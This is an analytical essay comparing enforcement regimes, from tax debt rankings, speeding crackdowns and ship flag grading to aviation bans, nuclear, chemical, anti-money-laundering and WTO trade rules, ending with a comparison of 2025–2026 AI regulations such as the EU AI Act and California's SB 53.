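The deadline made the top 400 much more likely to pay. The 12-week promise barely helped, and taxpayers at the bottom became slightly less likely to pay than they would have been without a rank, possibly because knowing their position reassured them. This is a drawback of publishing the order, since a leading actor that arranged to come last on a safety regulator's list would learn from it that it had little to fear for now.

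Receiving a legal writ raised payments about as much as being in the top 400, even though the district often failed to follow up. Kapon and colleagues take this as a sign that taxpayers were not carefully calculating their chances. Because the ranked group received fewer writs, it was at a disadvantage. In a simulation that gave both groups equal numbers of writs, the ranking raised revenue by 10.8 per cent. The five-month trial was too short to show whether taxpayers would still respond after several years of writs without follow-up.

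Simulations of other versions are useful for anyone designing such a list:

| Version | Extra revenue | Garnishments |
|---|---|---|
| As the district ran it | 7.5% | 557 |
| With as many writs as the control group | 10.8% | 547 |
| Ranked by debt alone | 12.3% | 595 |
| Simplified version the district adopted | 11.3% | 641 |

Ranking people by debt alone raised at least as much revenue as a score built from predictions about each person. A regulator may therefore lose little by ranking by debt, which taxpayers can check for themselves, unlike a prediction, though here it required about 40 more garnishments. The district chose two rounds of deadlines for 500 people plus many writs, which was simpler to run but relied on more punishment.

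Everyone in the trial had already broken the rule, and their place on the list depended on their debt and how likely they were to pay it. The district was not competing with any of them. The result supports concentrating on known violators, but not putting a rival at the top of the list.

### Announced crackdowns on speeding

Police can also concentrate on a group whose members are no worse than anyone else. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) reached much the same theoretical conclusion as Lando and Shavell about focusing limited resources on an arbitrary group. They then examined what happened when Belgian police focused their enforcement this way on three highways in East Flanders between 2000 and 2003.

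The police announced which stretch of road they would check and roughly when. They planned the schedule at least a month ahead and rotated the checks among roads fairly mechanically. They also ran unannounced checks, and hid the radar in both cases, so Eeckhout and colleagues could compare warned and unwarned drivers. A driver's chance of passing an active radar was between 20 and 24 per cent when a check had been announced, and between 1 and 2 per cent otherwise.

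The table gives the range of estimates from three statistical models.

| Highway | Drivers speeding without an announcement | Fall when police announced checks |
|---|---|---|
| A10 | 3.0–3.1% | 5.0–15.5% |
| A14 | 5.0–5.4% | 8.0–18.7% |
| R4 | 4.2–4.4% | 1.9–8.6% |

On the A14, the chance of detection rose about fifteenfold, yet speeding fell by less than a fifth. Many drivers may not have heard the announcement, though how many cannot be determined from the data. The crackdown did not bring about general compliance. On the A10, the expected number of tickets per 100 cars rose about 19-fold on announced days, from 0.026 to 0.505, whereas in Kleiman and Kilmer's model a bigger threat leads to less punishment.

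Eeckhout and colleagues estimated that 10,000 more tickets would deter about 4,000 speeders, and that the lives saved would roughly justify the expense. Boston's officials spoke directly to a few hundred people at most, named the conduct that had prompted the warning, and came back if it resumed. The Belgian police, by contrast, addressed all road users, and a driver who ignored the warning faced nothing worse the next time.

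In 2002, the police could issue more than twice as many tickets as in 2000. As the theory recommends, they used the extra capacity to announce checks more often, in about 6 per cent of possible time slots instead of about 1 per cent, and kept the intensity of each check much the same. In theory, watching one road permanently would have worked equally well. The police rotated the checks instead, and Eeckhout and colleagues suspect they did so to share the burden fairly. Rotation gave the police the benefits of concentration without a permanent target, and a safety inspectorate that has to concentrate on some members could do the same.

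Announcing a crackdown is a mistake if violators can easily avoid it. Belgian drivers would have had to take slow country roads to bypass a highway, but drunk drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan had side routes. Chicago Policy Review's *Drunk Drivers* describes an experiment in Rajasthan in which police randomly varied the place and timing of checkpoints and gave no official notice. Night-time accidents fell by 17 per cent and deaths by 25 per cent.

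### How ports grade flags

In policing and tax collection, the enforcer has authority over its targets. Merchant ships are harder to regulate because a ship is regulated mainly by the country where its owner registers it (the flag state), and some flag states attract owners by requiring little of them. In response, port authorities inspect foreign ships. Under the Paris Memorandum, an agreement among European and Canadian maritime authorities, inspectors check visiting ships against international conventions and detain those that are unsafe to sail.

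The Memorandum's members also grade flag states from the results of the previous three years. Their long-standing formula takes a detention rate of 7 per cent as the benchmark and leaves a margin for chance. If inspectors have examined a flag's ships N times, the limits are

0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.0651N)

0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(0.0651N)

Flags with more detentions than the upper limit go on the black list, those with fewer than the lower limit go on the white list, and those in between go on the grey list. The formula excludes flags with fewer than 30 inspections.

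For a flag with 300 inspections, the benchmark is 21 detentions and the limits are 28.8 and 13.2. The flag is black with 29 or more detentions, white with 13 or fewer, and grey otherwise. A flag whose ships have a true detention rate of exactly 7 per cent will still land on the black list by chance about once in twenty times, so the members have in effect published the rate of false sanctions they tolerate.

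The same detention rate can lead to different grades. A flag with 18 detentions in 300 inspections is grey, but one with 180 in 3,000 is white, although the rate is 6 per cent in both cases. The grades differ because more inspections leave less room for doubt, not because the system favours large registers. At 9 per cent, the large flag is black and the small one is still grey. Small registers do have one real grievance, since a flag with fewer than about 50 inspections cannot reach the white list even if inspectors detain none of its ships.

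Under rules the members introduced in 2011, a flag's grade counts towards a ship's risk profile, along with the ship's age, type, operator and own record. Inspectors visit high-risk ships about every six months and may leave low-risk ships alone for two or three years, a split that resembles Harrington's two groups of firms. The rules also ban a black-flagged ship from the region's ports after more than two detentions in three years, and a grey-flagged ship after more than two in two years. White-flagged ships face no such ban. Two ships with the same record can therefore face different penalties because other ships under their flags have different records, much as one gang member in Boston was punished for another's shooting.

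A shipowner has options that a gang member lacked. The owner can repair the ship to improve its own record, or move it to a better flag so that the failings of other ships under the old flag no longer count in its profile. Changing flags does not erase the ship's past detentions, because its history is kept under a permanent identification number. The flag state has to wait longer for its grade to improve, because bad results count for three years. This delay makes the grade more reliable but weakens the immediate reward for improvement.

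The Paris Memorandum's formula for grading flags is among the clearest examples of impersonal enforcement that names its targets. It applies to members' own flags as well as to those of non-members. The United States is not a member, so European and Canadian inspectors grade American ships by a rule it has no vote on. But the grade matters only in proportion to the size of a country's registered fleet, and the American merchant fleet is small for such a powerful country.

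Grades, extra inspections and port bans all take effect together, so if detentions fell after a flag went on the black list, it would be unclear which of them had worked. Careless owners might also have moved their ships to another register, making the flag look safer even though the same ships were still sailing.

### Audits, downgrades and bans in aviation

Aviation comes closer to separating these effects, because three bodies judge national regulators by similar standards but attach different consequences. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration and the European Union each decide how to treat foreign airlines.

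| Programme | Who it covers | What a bad result brings | How to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO audits | All member states | Publicity | Correct the faults and satisfy ICAO |
| US assessments | States whose airlines serve the US or want to | No new flights to the US | Pass a new assessment |
| EU list | Single airlines, or all airlines from a state | A ban from EU airspace | Show the EU that safety has improved |

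ICAO's audits are the most impersonal of the three. Every member state, including the United States, answers the same questions, and ICAO runs no airline. It cannot ground aircraft, so a poor audit hurts a country mainly because passengers, insurers and other governments can read the results.

The American programme, which began in 1992, assesses countries rather than individual airlines. If a country's regulator falls short of ICAO standards, its airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add any, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those foreign airlines' flights under American flight numbers. These restrictions apply even to well-run airlines, so such an airline has a reason to press its government for reform, if the government listens.

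The EU's list of banned airlines, begun in 2006, can distinguish between airlines from the same country. The EU banned every Indonesian airline in 2007. It lifted the ban on Garuda, the national carrier, and three others in 2009, but did not lift the last of the Indonesian bans until 2018. An airline that improved faster than its regulator could therefore leave the list early, which is how conduct-based targeting should work.

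Regulators responded differently after ICAO publicly flagged serious weaknesses in Thailand's oversight in 2015. The United States downgraded Thailand later that year, while the EU decided against listing any Thai airline. Even this case does not isolate the effect of publicity. An ICAO finding carries an implied threat from others even when ICAO itself threatens nothing, so Thai officials responding to the warning also had to consider the American and European markets.

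Effects on accidents are harder still to establish, because fatal crashes are rare. Suppose a country's airlines have a fatal accident once every five years on average. A ban that halved the risk would reduce the expected number over the next decade from two to one. But even with no change in risk, the country would have one or none about 41 per cent of the time. A single country's record is therefore weak evidence, and a researcher who pools many countries has to allow for safety improving almost everywhere. A ban also protects European passengers and airspace by keeping the airline out, whether or not the airline becomes safer at home. Because of this incapacitation effect, a fall in accidents within Europe would not show that the threat of listing deters anyone.

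The United States and the European Union both restrict foreign airlines that compete with their own, so it is natural to suspect them of favoring domestic airlines. Some cases count against that suspicion. The United States downgraded Israel from 2008 to 2012 and Mexico from 2021 to 2023, despite its close political ties with Israel and enormous trade with Mexico. The Mexican downgrade also hurt American airlines that sold seats on their Mexican partners' flights. Commercial ties can make a sanction more tempting, but they can also make it more harmful to the enforcer's own side.

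Russia is a harder case. In April 2022, weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, the EU added 21 Russian airlines to its air safety list. The European Commission insisted that this was a safety decision, because Russia had let airlines fly foreign-owned aircraft without valid safety certificates. That is a serious breach in itself, but the EU had already closed its airspace to Russian aircraft, so the airlines had little left to lose from the listing and almost nothing to regain by complying.

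These examples cannot show whether political ties predict which countries get listed, because they leave out the countries that avoided listing. A fair test would compare states with similar ICAO audit results to see whether allies and trading partners of the United States or the EU were penalized less often. ICAO's uniform audits make that comparison possible in principle, which is a good reason to have an impartial body collect the evidence even where interested parties impose the penalties.

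The arrangement still favours the strongest members. ICAO can publicly criticise American or European regulators, but a small country that turned away American airlines in response would lose far more than the airlines would.

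## The record of leading states under nuclear, chemical, financial and trade rules

As in aviation, the weaker members of some other international regimes would hurt themselves by penalising the strongest. Leading states have lived for decades under international rules on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, money laundering and trade. The table compares what those rules require of leading states, who checks their compliance, and who can stop a penalty.

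| Regime | Leaders' duties on paper | Who checks | Who can stop a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Five states may keep their weapons | International inspectors, at sites the five offer | Any of the same five, in the UN Security Council |
| Chemical weapons | Same as everyone's | International inspectors | No single member, unless the case goes to the Security Council |
| Money laundering | Same as everyone's | Officials from other members | Members decide by consensus |
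| Trade | Same as everyone's | Any member that sues | Since 2019, the losing side, by appealing |

### Nuclear weapons and the five exempt states

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 openly exempts its leading members. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Although the definition is worded as a general rule, no other state could qualify because the date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature.

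Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, all members except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. The five promise not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. They have invited the IAEA to inspect some of their civilian sites, but they choose which sites to offer, and the agency visits only a handful. Any amendment to the treaty needs the consent of all five.

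The heaviest penalties come from the UN Security Council. A binding decision needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) explains, and the permanent members are the same five states. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, went to the International Court of Justice instead and sued all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to pursue disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's general jurisdiction. The judges dismissed those three cases in 2016 because they found no prior dispute between the parties, without ruling on whether anyone had broken the disarmament promise.

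States outside the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have received very different treatment for similar conduct. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions within a week and tightened them repeatedly until 2017. When India and Pakistan tested bombs in 1998, the Council condemned them but imposed no sanctions. The United States imposed its own sanctions on both countries but lifted most of them within a few years. Exporting countries had created the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to India's first test in 1974, but in 2008 the United States persuaded the group to let its members sell India civilian nuclear technology.

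The law explains part of the difference. India never signed the treaty and so did not violate it, whereas North Korea joined and then left. But a regime that penalises only states that join gives any state considering nuclear weapons a reason to stay out.

Israel never joined either. Maddux and Macdonald (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, discuss research by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller on how the United States dealt with Israel, South Africa and Pakistan. The United States tried to stop all three from building nuclear weapons and, when that failed, pressed them to hide what they had and not to test. Macdonald accepts that the United States did more to oppose these programmes than critics had thought, but suspects it would have done even more against less valuable partners. Hal Brands, another reviewer in the forum, quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, as saying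 that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but "will now set that aside for the time being".

An enforcer may also have good reason to keep quiet about a violation. *Spotlight's Harsh Glare* examines when the United States, the regime's strongest advocate, publicises the violations it knows about. Exposing one violator can convince other states that the rules are failing and that they should arm too. But discretion to stay silent for this reason also lets the enforcer protect a friendly state.

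### Threats that worked on allies

Despite this leniency, Miller (2014) found in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that the threat of American sanctions has deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes. Congress made the threat credible in the late 1970s by writing it into law. Since then, states that rely on the United States for trade and protection, including its allies, have dropped the idea early because they have the most to lose. Sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way. Only isolated governments go ahead with such programmes, and sanctions hurt them least.

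Suppose ten states want nuclear weapons. Eight depend on the United States and give up when it threatens sanctions. The other two are isolated and carry on even after the United States sanctions them. A researcher who counts only the sanctions imposed will find no successes in two attempts, although the threat of sanctions prevented eight of the ten programmes.

Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have since, according to Nicholas Miller of Brown University. He credits the threat of sanctions, citing statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000 and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan, which gave up programmes they had already begun. The threat probably deserves only part of the credit, because exporters also tightened their controls after India's 1974 test and more countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

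The finding fits the theory of the deterrence margin. An ally that breaks the rules risks a valuable relationship with the United States, while a rival that the United States already shuns has little to gain by complying unless it can expect sanctions relief.

Miller (2019) urged American officials to make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful, and to stop withholding it over unrelated disputes. The United States had done the opposite in 2018, when it left the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme and restored its sanctions, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Complying no longer brought Iran the relief it had been promised, and about a year later it began to exceed the limits.

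The threat may also be becoming less effective against allies. Bell (2023) argues that the factors behind past American success are all in decline, so Washington will have to "pay more" for each non-proliferation deal. *Liberal norms or coercive counterproliferation* (2025) argues that threatening a fellow democracy such as South Korea undermines the American claim to lead the democracies and encourages others watching to hedge.

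### Superpowers that enforced together

Coe and Vaynman (2015) offer an explanation of why the United States and the Soviet Union were willing to coerce other states, even though coercion takes substantial resources. In their theory, widespread non-proliferation requires the superpowers to collude in coercing the states that still want the bomb. The superpowers can sustain this only if most other states comply voluntarily, which those states do because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers.

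Suppose 30 states could build nuclear weapons, stopping one takes 4 units of effort, and each superpower would spend up to 15 units to have all 30 go without. If 25 comply voluntarily, stopping the other five takes 20 units, which is too much for one superpower but worthwhile for two that contribute 10 each. If only 22 comply, each superpower's share rises to 16 and neither will act. Acting together also protects each superpower from being the only one to restrain its allies.

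Coe and Vaynman found support for the theory in the treaty's negotiation and in data on how the superpowers reacted to states that failed to join or comply. They trace the collusion to the trouble that newly nuclear allies had caused each superpower, France for the United States and China for the Soviet Union. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, also writing in the forum, doubts this. He thinks the superpowers were led to cooperate more by the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States and its fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany.

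The theory provides the best defence of the five states' exemption. The superpowers were unlikely to police a treaty that required them to disarm first, so the other members may have accepted inequality in exchange for enforcement. Stone describes a similar bargain, but this treaty grants the leaders their privilege openly.

Other members get their side of the bargain only while the leading states agree on whom to restrain. Macdonald asked in 2017 what would happen if the United States became unwilling to enforce the regime, and whether China would share the burden as the Soviet Union had. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The sanctions stayed in force, but the Security Council lost its own means of finding out who was breaking them.

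### Iran since the bombing

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's safeguards system, IAEA inspectors report to a board of 35 states, which can find a country non-compliant and refer it to the Security Council. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran non-compliant for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, which inspectors had been investigating since 2018. Israel, which has never joined the treaty, attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, before the board had referred the case to the Security Council. The United States, which is exempt from the treaty's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons, soon joined the attack.

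The board postponed the referral three times, according to ABP Live, and made it only on 9 September 2026, six months after a second war began. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reported that the Council was unlikely to act because Russia and China, which had voted against the referral, could veto any penalty.

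UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 through an unusual clause in the 2015 nuclear agreement. A party to the agreement could bring the old sanctions back unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote, and no member could veto their return. Russia and China reject the result as invalid, which weakens the sanctions in practice. Still, the clause shows that drafters can write a rule so that a veto preserves a penalty instead of protecting the violator.

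The attacks damaged the inspections that conduct-based enforcement depends on. Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the agency could give no information on the stockpile's size or location. Iran had told the agency that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that by November inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant but none of the bombed sites, and that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted material to weapons.

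In Kleiman's terms, the bombing may have incapacitated part of the programme, but it is less clear how it would deter Iran from rebuilding in secret. An enforcer that can't tell whether Iran is complying can't reliably reward it for complying, and Iran has reason to doubt that compliance would protect it. Fakti's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* reports that Iran still called itself a member in late November 2026, though a powerful clerical assembly had asked the authorities to discuss leaving.

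The dispute also caused the treaty's 2026 review conference, which ended in New York on 22 May, to fail. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes a disagreement over a sentence in the final draft that said Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats said the United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its inspected facilities.

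Every non-nuclear member has already accepted the duty in that sentence, so naming Iran added an accusation but no new rule. The accusation had some basis in Iran's conduct, unlike a sanction aimed purely at a rival, because the board had found a violation. But according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), the drafters had cut the reference to that finding, so the text named Iran without giving the reason. They had also cut their concerns about North Korea and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to their expired arms treaty.

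The 11th NPT review conference was the third in a row to fail. The United States had blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and Russia had objected in 2022 to wording about a Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupied. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these meetings should not focus on regional issues. Any member can prevent consensus at a review conference, so Iran had as much power over the text as the United States, but only the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a penalty.

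Kaplow (2014) argues that states whose restraint depends on other members' restraint look at a regime's track record when they decide whether to comply, and finds strong support for this in data on nuclear violations. Each violation that leading states excuse may therefore make the next one more likely, even if the rules never change.

### Chemical weapons and the missed deadline

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same rules to every member. Each must declare and destroy its chemical weapons under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The deadline was April 2007, and members could extend it to April 2012 at the latest. By then the United States had destroyed about 90 per cent of its stockpile and Russia about 60 per cent. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

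In December 2011, once it was clear that the United States and Russia would miss the final deadline for destroying their chemical weapons, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 101 to 1 to let them continue the work with extra reporting and no penalty. Only Iran voted against. Libya also missed the deadline and received the same treatment, which suggests that the decision was not favouritism. A penalty would not have sped up the work much, because American officials were struggling with safety problems and local opposition to incinerators. Inspectors could see that the destruction was continuing.

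The convention's strongest tool against a powerful member that cheats is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at short notice, anywhere in another member's territory, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. The second-order enforcement problem is a likely reason, since a correct accusation may anger a powerful member even more than a false one. The United States' 1998 implementing law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

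In 2002 the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the budget of the chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, accused its director-general, José Bustani, of mismanagement and led a campaign to dismiss him. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which could have put inspectors there before the American invasion. The members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get the job back.

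Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have been tougher on Syria, but slowly. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. In 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the UN-backed team that assigned blame for attacks. In 2018 the members responded by giving the OPCW that task, in a vote Russia could not veto. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15.

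Losing the right to vote in The Hague is a mild penalty for gassing civilians, but the procedure is a useful precedent because weaker members moved the job of assigning blame to a body that no single state could block. These members have done less about Russia, which Western governments blame for nerve-agent attacks on the former spy Sergei Skripal in 2018 and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Russia denies both. It lost its seat on the Executive Council in a 2023 election but kept its vote among the full membership.

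### Money laundering and the banks that punish

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Officials from other members assess each country's laws and how well they work. The task force cannot fine anyone, but it publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses that have agreed to fix them and a "black list" of the worst cases. Banks decide how to respond to each list.

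The political scientist Julia Morse, who studied the lists in a 2019 article and in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), found that listed countries were quicker than others to pass laws against terrorist financing that met the task force's standards. The pressure came largely from banks, which treat a listed country as riskier to do business with. In 2021 the economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. These findings are good evidence that naming a country for its conduct can change its laws. But passing a law is easier than enforcing it, so the amount of money criminals launder may have changed less.

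The United States has long been one of the easiest places to set up a company without revealing who owns it. In 2016 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, rated it non-compliant with four of its 40 recommendations, including the one on company ownership, and gave it the lowest grade on one of 11 tests of effectiveness. The task force did not then add the United States to its public lists of countries with weak controls.

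Under the Financial Action Task Force's published rules at the time, a country faced a review that could lead to listing if it had poor ratings on 20 recommendations or on three of six core ones, or if it did badly enough on the tests of effectiveness. The United States met none of these conditions, and a small country with the same results would also have avoided review. The rules treated countries alike, but they counted faults without weighing the harm they cause. A single gap in the world's largest financial system may hide more dirty money than 20 gaps on a small island. In 2024 the task force partly addressed this by directing its reviews towards members, rich countries and those with large financial sectors.

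In 2021 Congress required most companies to report their owners to the government, and the task force raised the American rating in 2024. A year later the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States from the requirement. The United States therefore received credit for complying and then undid most of the reform without an immediate penalty.

The Financial Action Task Force has put its own members on its grey list, including Iceland in 2019, Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. It might even find the votes to list the United States, but banks would have to enforce the penalty. Banks lose little by turning away Icelandic customers, but few international banks could survive without access to the dollar.

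### Trade and the leader that lost in court

Trade has the best-documented record, because members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) sue one another and the rulings are public. The United States has filed 124 complaints, more than any other member, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026), and it is also a frequent defendant. If a member loses and does not change its policy, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually with tariffs equal to the harm it suffers.

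The table shows how the United States responded to five of its best-known defeats.

| Dispute | Winner | Retaliation at stake, per year | American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel tariffs | EU and seven others | $2.2 billion (EU alone) | Lifted the tariffs in 2003, within a month of the final ruling |
| Tax breaks for exporters | EU | $4 billion | Repealed them in 2004, after the EU had imposed tariffs |
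| Cotton subsidies | Brazil | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Paid Brazil $147 million a year, then $300 million to settle |
| Meat labels | Canada and Mexico | $1 billion | Repealed the rules for beef and pork in 2015 |
| Online gambling | Antigua and Barbuda | $21 million | Did not lift the restrictions or reach a settlement |

The United States gave way to large trading partners, bought off a mid-sized one and ignored a tiny one. Five famous cases are not a representative sample, and the size of the threat is not the only influence on compliance. Rachel Brewster and Adam Chilton studied the wider American record in 2014 and found that compliance depended heavily on whether the president could comply alone or needed Congress.

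Even so, Antigua had little leverage. It had claimed $3.4 billion a year, but arbitrators allowed only $21 million, about $1.45 for every $1 million of American output. Tariffs on American goods would mainly have raised prices for Antiguans, so the arbitrators let Antigua suspend its protection of American copyrights instead. This was a more promising threat, but Antigua has hardly used it. The same rule applied to both countries and the court was honest, but the ruling did not effectively bind the United States.

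Large partners have a different problem, because retaliation doesn't cover harm done before the ruling. Suppose a tariff is worth 10 a year to a government, a case against it takes three years, and retaliation would then cost the government 15 a year. If the government drops the tariff on the day retaliation starts, it gains 30 and loses nothing. It appears in the records as having complied, though the rule never deterred it. The American steel tariffs, for example, lasted 21 months.

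Since 2019 it has been easier for a WTO member that loses a case to avoid the ruling. A first-round ruling does not take effect while it is under appeal, and the Appellate Body, which heard appeals, no longer has any judges. Appointments need consensus, and the United States, alleging that the judges had exceeded their powers, refused to fill vacancies until too few remained to hear a case. In September 2026 it blocked the process for the 100th time (McLoone 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). The trade world calls an appeal to the empty body an appeal "into the void". The Mail & Guardian counts 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year.

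The blockade suggests that the old system's rulings had force, since a state that could ignore them without consequence would have had little reason to disable the court that issued them. It also let other states escape rulings, as Indonesia did in 2022 after losing a case to the EU over nickel exports. When a leading state exempts itself by disabling the enforcer, the exemption at least extends equally to others, but the leading state also loses a remedy for its own complaints.

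Brazil is now using what is left of the WTO's dispute system to challenge American tariffs. In July 2026 the United States imposed extra duties that reach a combined 37.5 per cent on some Brazilian goods. According to Exame's *EUA bloqueiam na OMC pedido do Brasil contra tarifas de até 37,5%* (2026), the duties affect about $9.3 billion of exports, measured by 2024 trade. The United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel of judges on 24 November. It cannot block a second request, which Brazil may make on 17 December. If the United States loses, however, it can stall the case by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear it.

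An American court has restrained the government more effectively. Exame notes that in February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down sweeping tariffs that President Trump had imposed without Congress. The administration then turned to a slower procedure under a 1974 trade law, which it used for the duties on Brazil. A leading state may obey its own judges when it would ignore foreign ones, so writing a regime's rules into that state's domestic law adds a means of enforcement that other members could not supply. But judges can enforce only the limits that the domestic law sets, and the 1974 act gives the president broad discretion.

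Other members have tried to keep enforcing the rules among themselves. In 2020 the EU, China, Brazil and others set up an interim appeals system, which had 61 members by March 2026, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. It had decided only two appeals, but its members have also promised not to block rulings in disputes with each other by appealing to the WTO's own appeals body, which no longer functions. The United States has not joined. dpa-AFX's *WTO Is Ineffective And Dysfunctional, Says USTR* (2026) reported that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, wrote in April that the country would act alone where necessary.

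WTO members had brought 55 new cases by October 2026 despite the paralysis, and the organisation's head, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, calls it a myth that the system has stopped functioning (The Jakarta Post, *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform*, 2026). She has a point, since many losing members choose not to appeal. But rulings that losing members willingly accept don't show whether the rules bind a leading state.

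### Rules that ask little of the leader

Even a perfect record of compliance may show only that a treaty requires little. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument in 1996, in response to scholars who had noticed that states mostly obey treaties without much enforcement, and who blamed most violations on vague rules or a lack of capacity. Downs and colleagues measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They argued that states can gain more by cheating on deeper treaties, so those treaties need stronger enforcement.

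Suppose a state would set its tariffs at 10 per cent without an agreement. A treaty that caps them at 9 per cent would change little, and the state would probably obey it without any threat. A cap of 2 per cent would bring everyone larger gains from trade, but would also strongly tempt the state to cheat. An observer who saw full compliance with the first treaty and some violations of the second might wrongly conclude that the first worked better.

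By this standard, it means nothing that the five nuclear powers have not violated the ban on acquiring nuclear weapons, because the ban does not apply to them. The United States' destruction of its chemical weapons is more impressive, since it took decades, cost tens of billions of dollars and was open to inspection throughout. But Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the stockpile in 1985, years before the chemical weapons convention existed, so the convention may mainly have added inspectors and made the decision harder to reverse. In finance, the United States already had many of the required controls on banks when it helped to write the standards. It failed on company ownership, where the standards required something American law did not.

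The best evidence that a leading state was bound by rules comes from cases where it wanted to break them and had started to do so. President Bush's steel tariffs are an example. He imposed them to please steel-making US states and lifted them 16 months early, when the European Union was about to put tariffs on goods from politically important states, including oranges from Florida.

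## AI regulation and treaty proposals, 2025 to 2026

No treaty yet polices the development of the most capable AI systems, so governments regulate them through their own laws and orders. The table compares four of these measures by what triggers them, whether the target could read the criteria beforehand, and whether the enforcer competes with the target.

| Measure | Trigger | Criteria known beforehand | Enforcer competes with target |
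|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU | Yes, though some duties are broad | Not directly, though European developers could gain |
| California's SB 53 | Training a very large model | Yes, but companies write much of the standard | No |
| US chip controls | The country of the buyer or user | Yes | Yes |
| Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic | Limits on how the military may use a model | The statute was public, but its reach was disputed | No, it is a customer |

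### Published duties in the European Union and California

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can contest that presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with less computation as posing systemic risk.

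These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require the company to withdraw a model from the European market.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that train a model using more than 10^26 operations and earn more than $500 million a year to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of sales for a company that earns $500 million but 0.002 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. The EU sets its maximum fine as a percentage of sales, so the maximum rises with the size of the company.

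SB 53 also lets each large developer write much of the standard that the state then enforces. The law could therefore penalise an ambitious company for breaking a promise that a less careful competitor never made. Publishing the promises may still help, because customers, employees and journalists can compare them.

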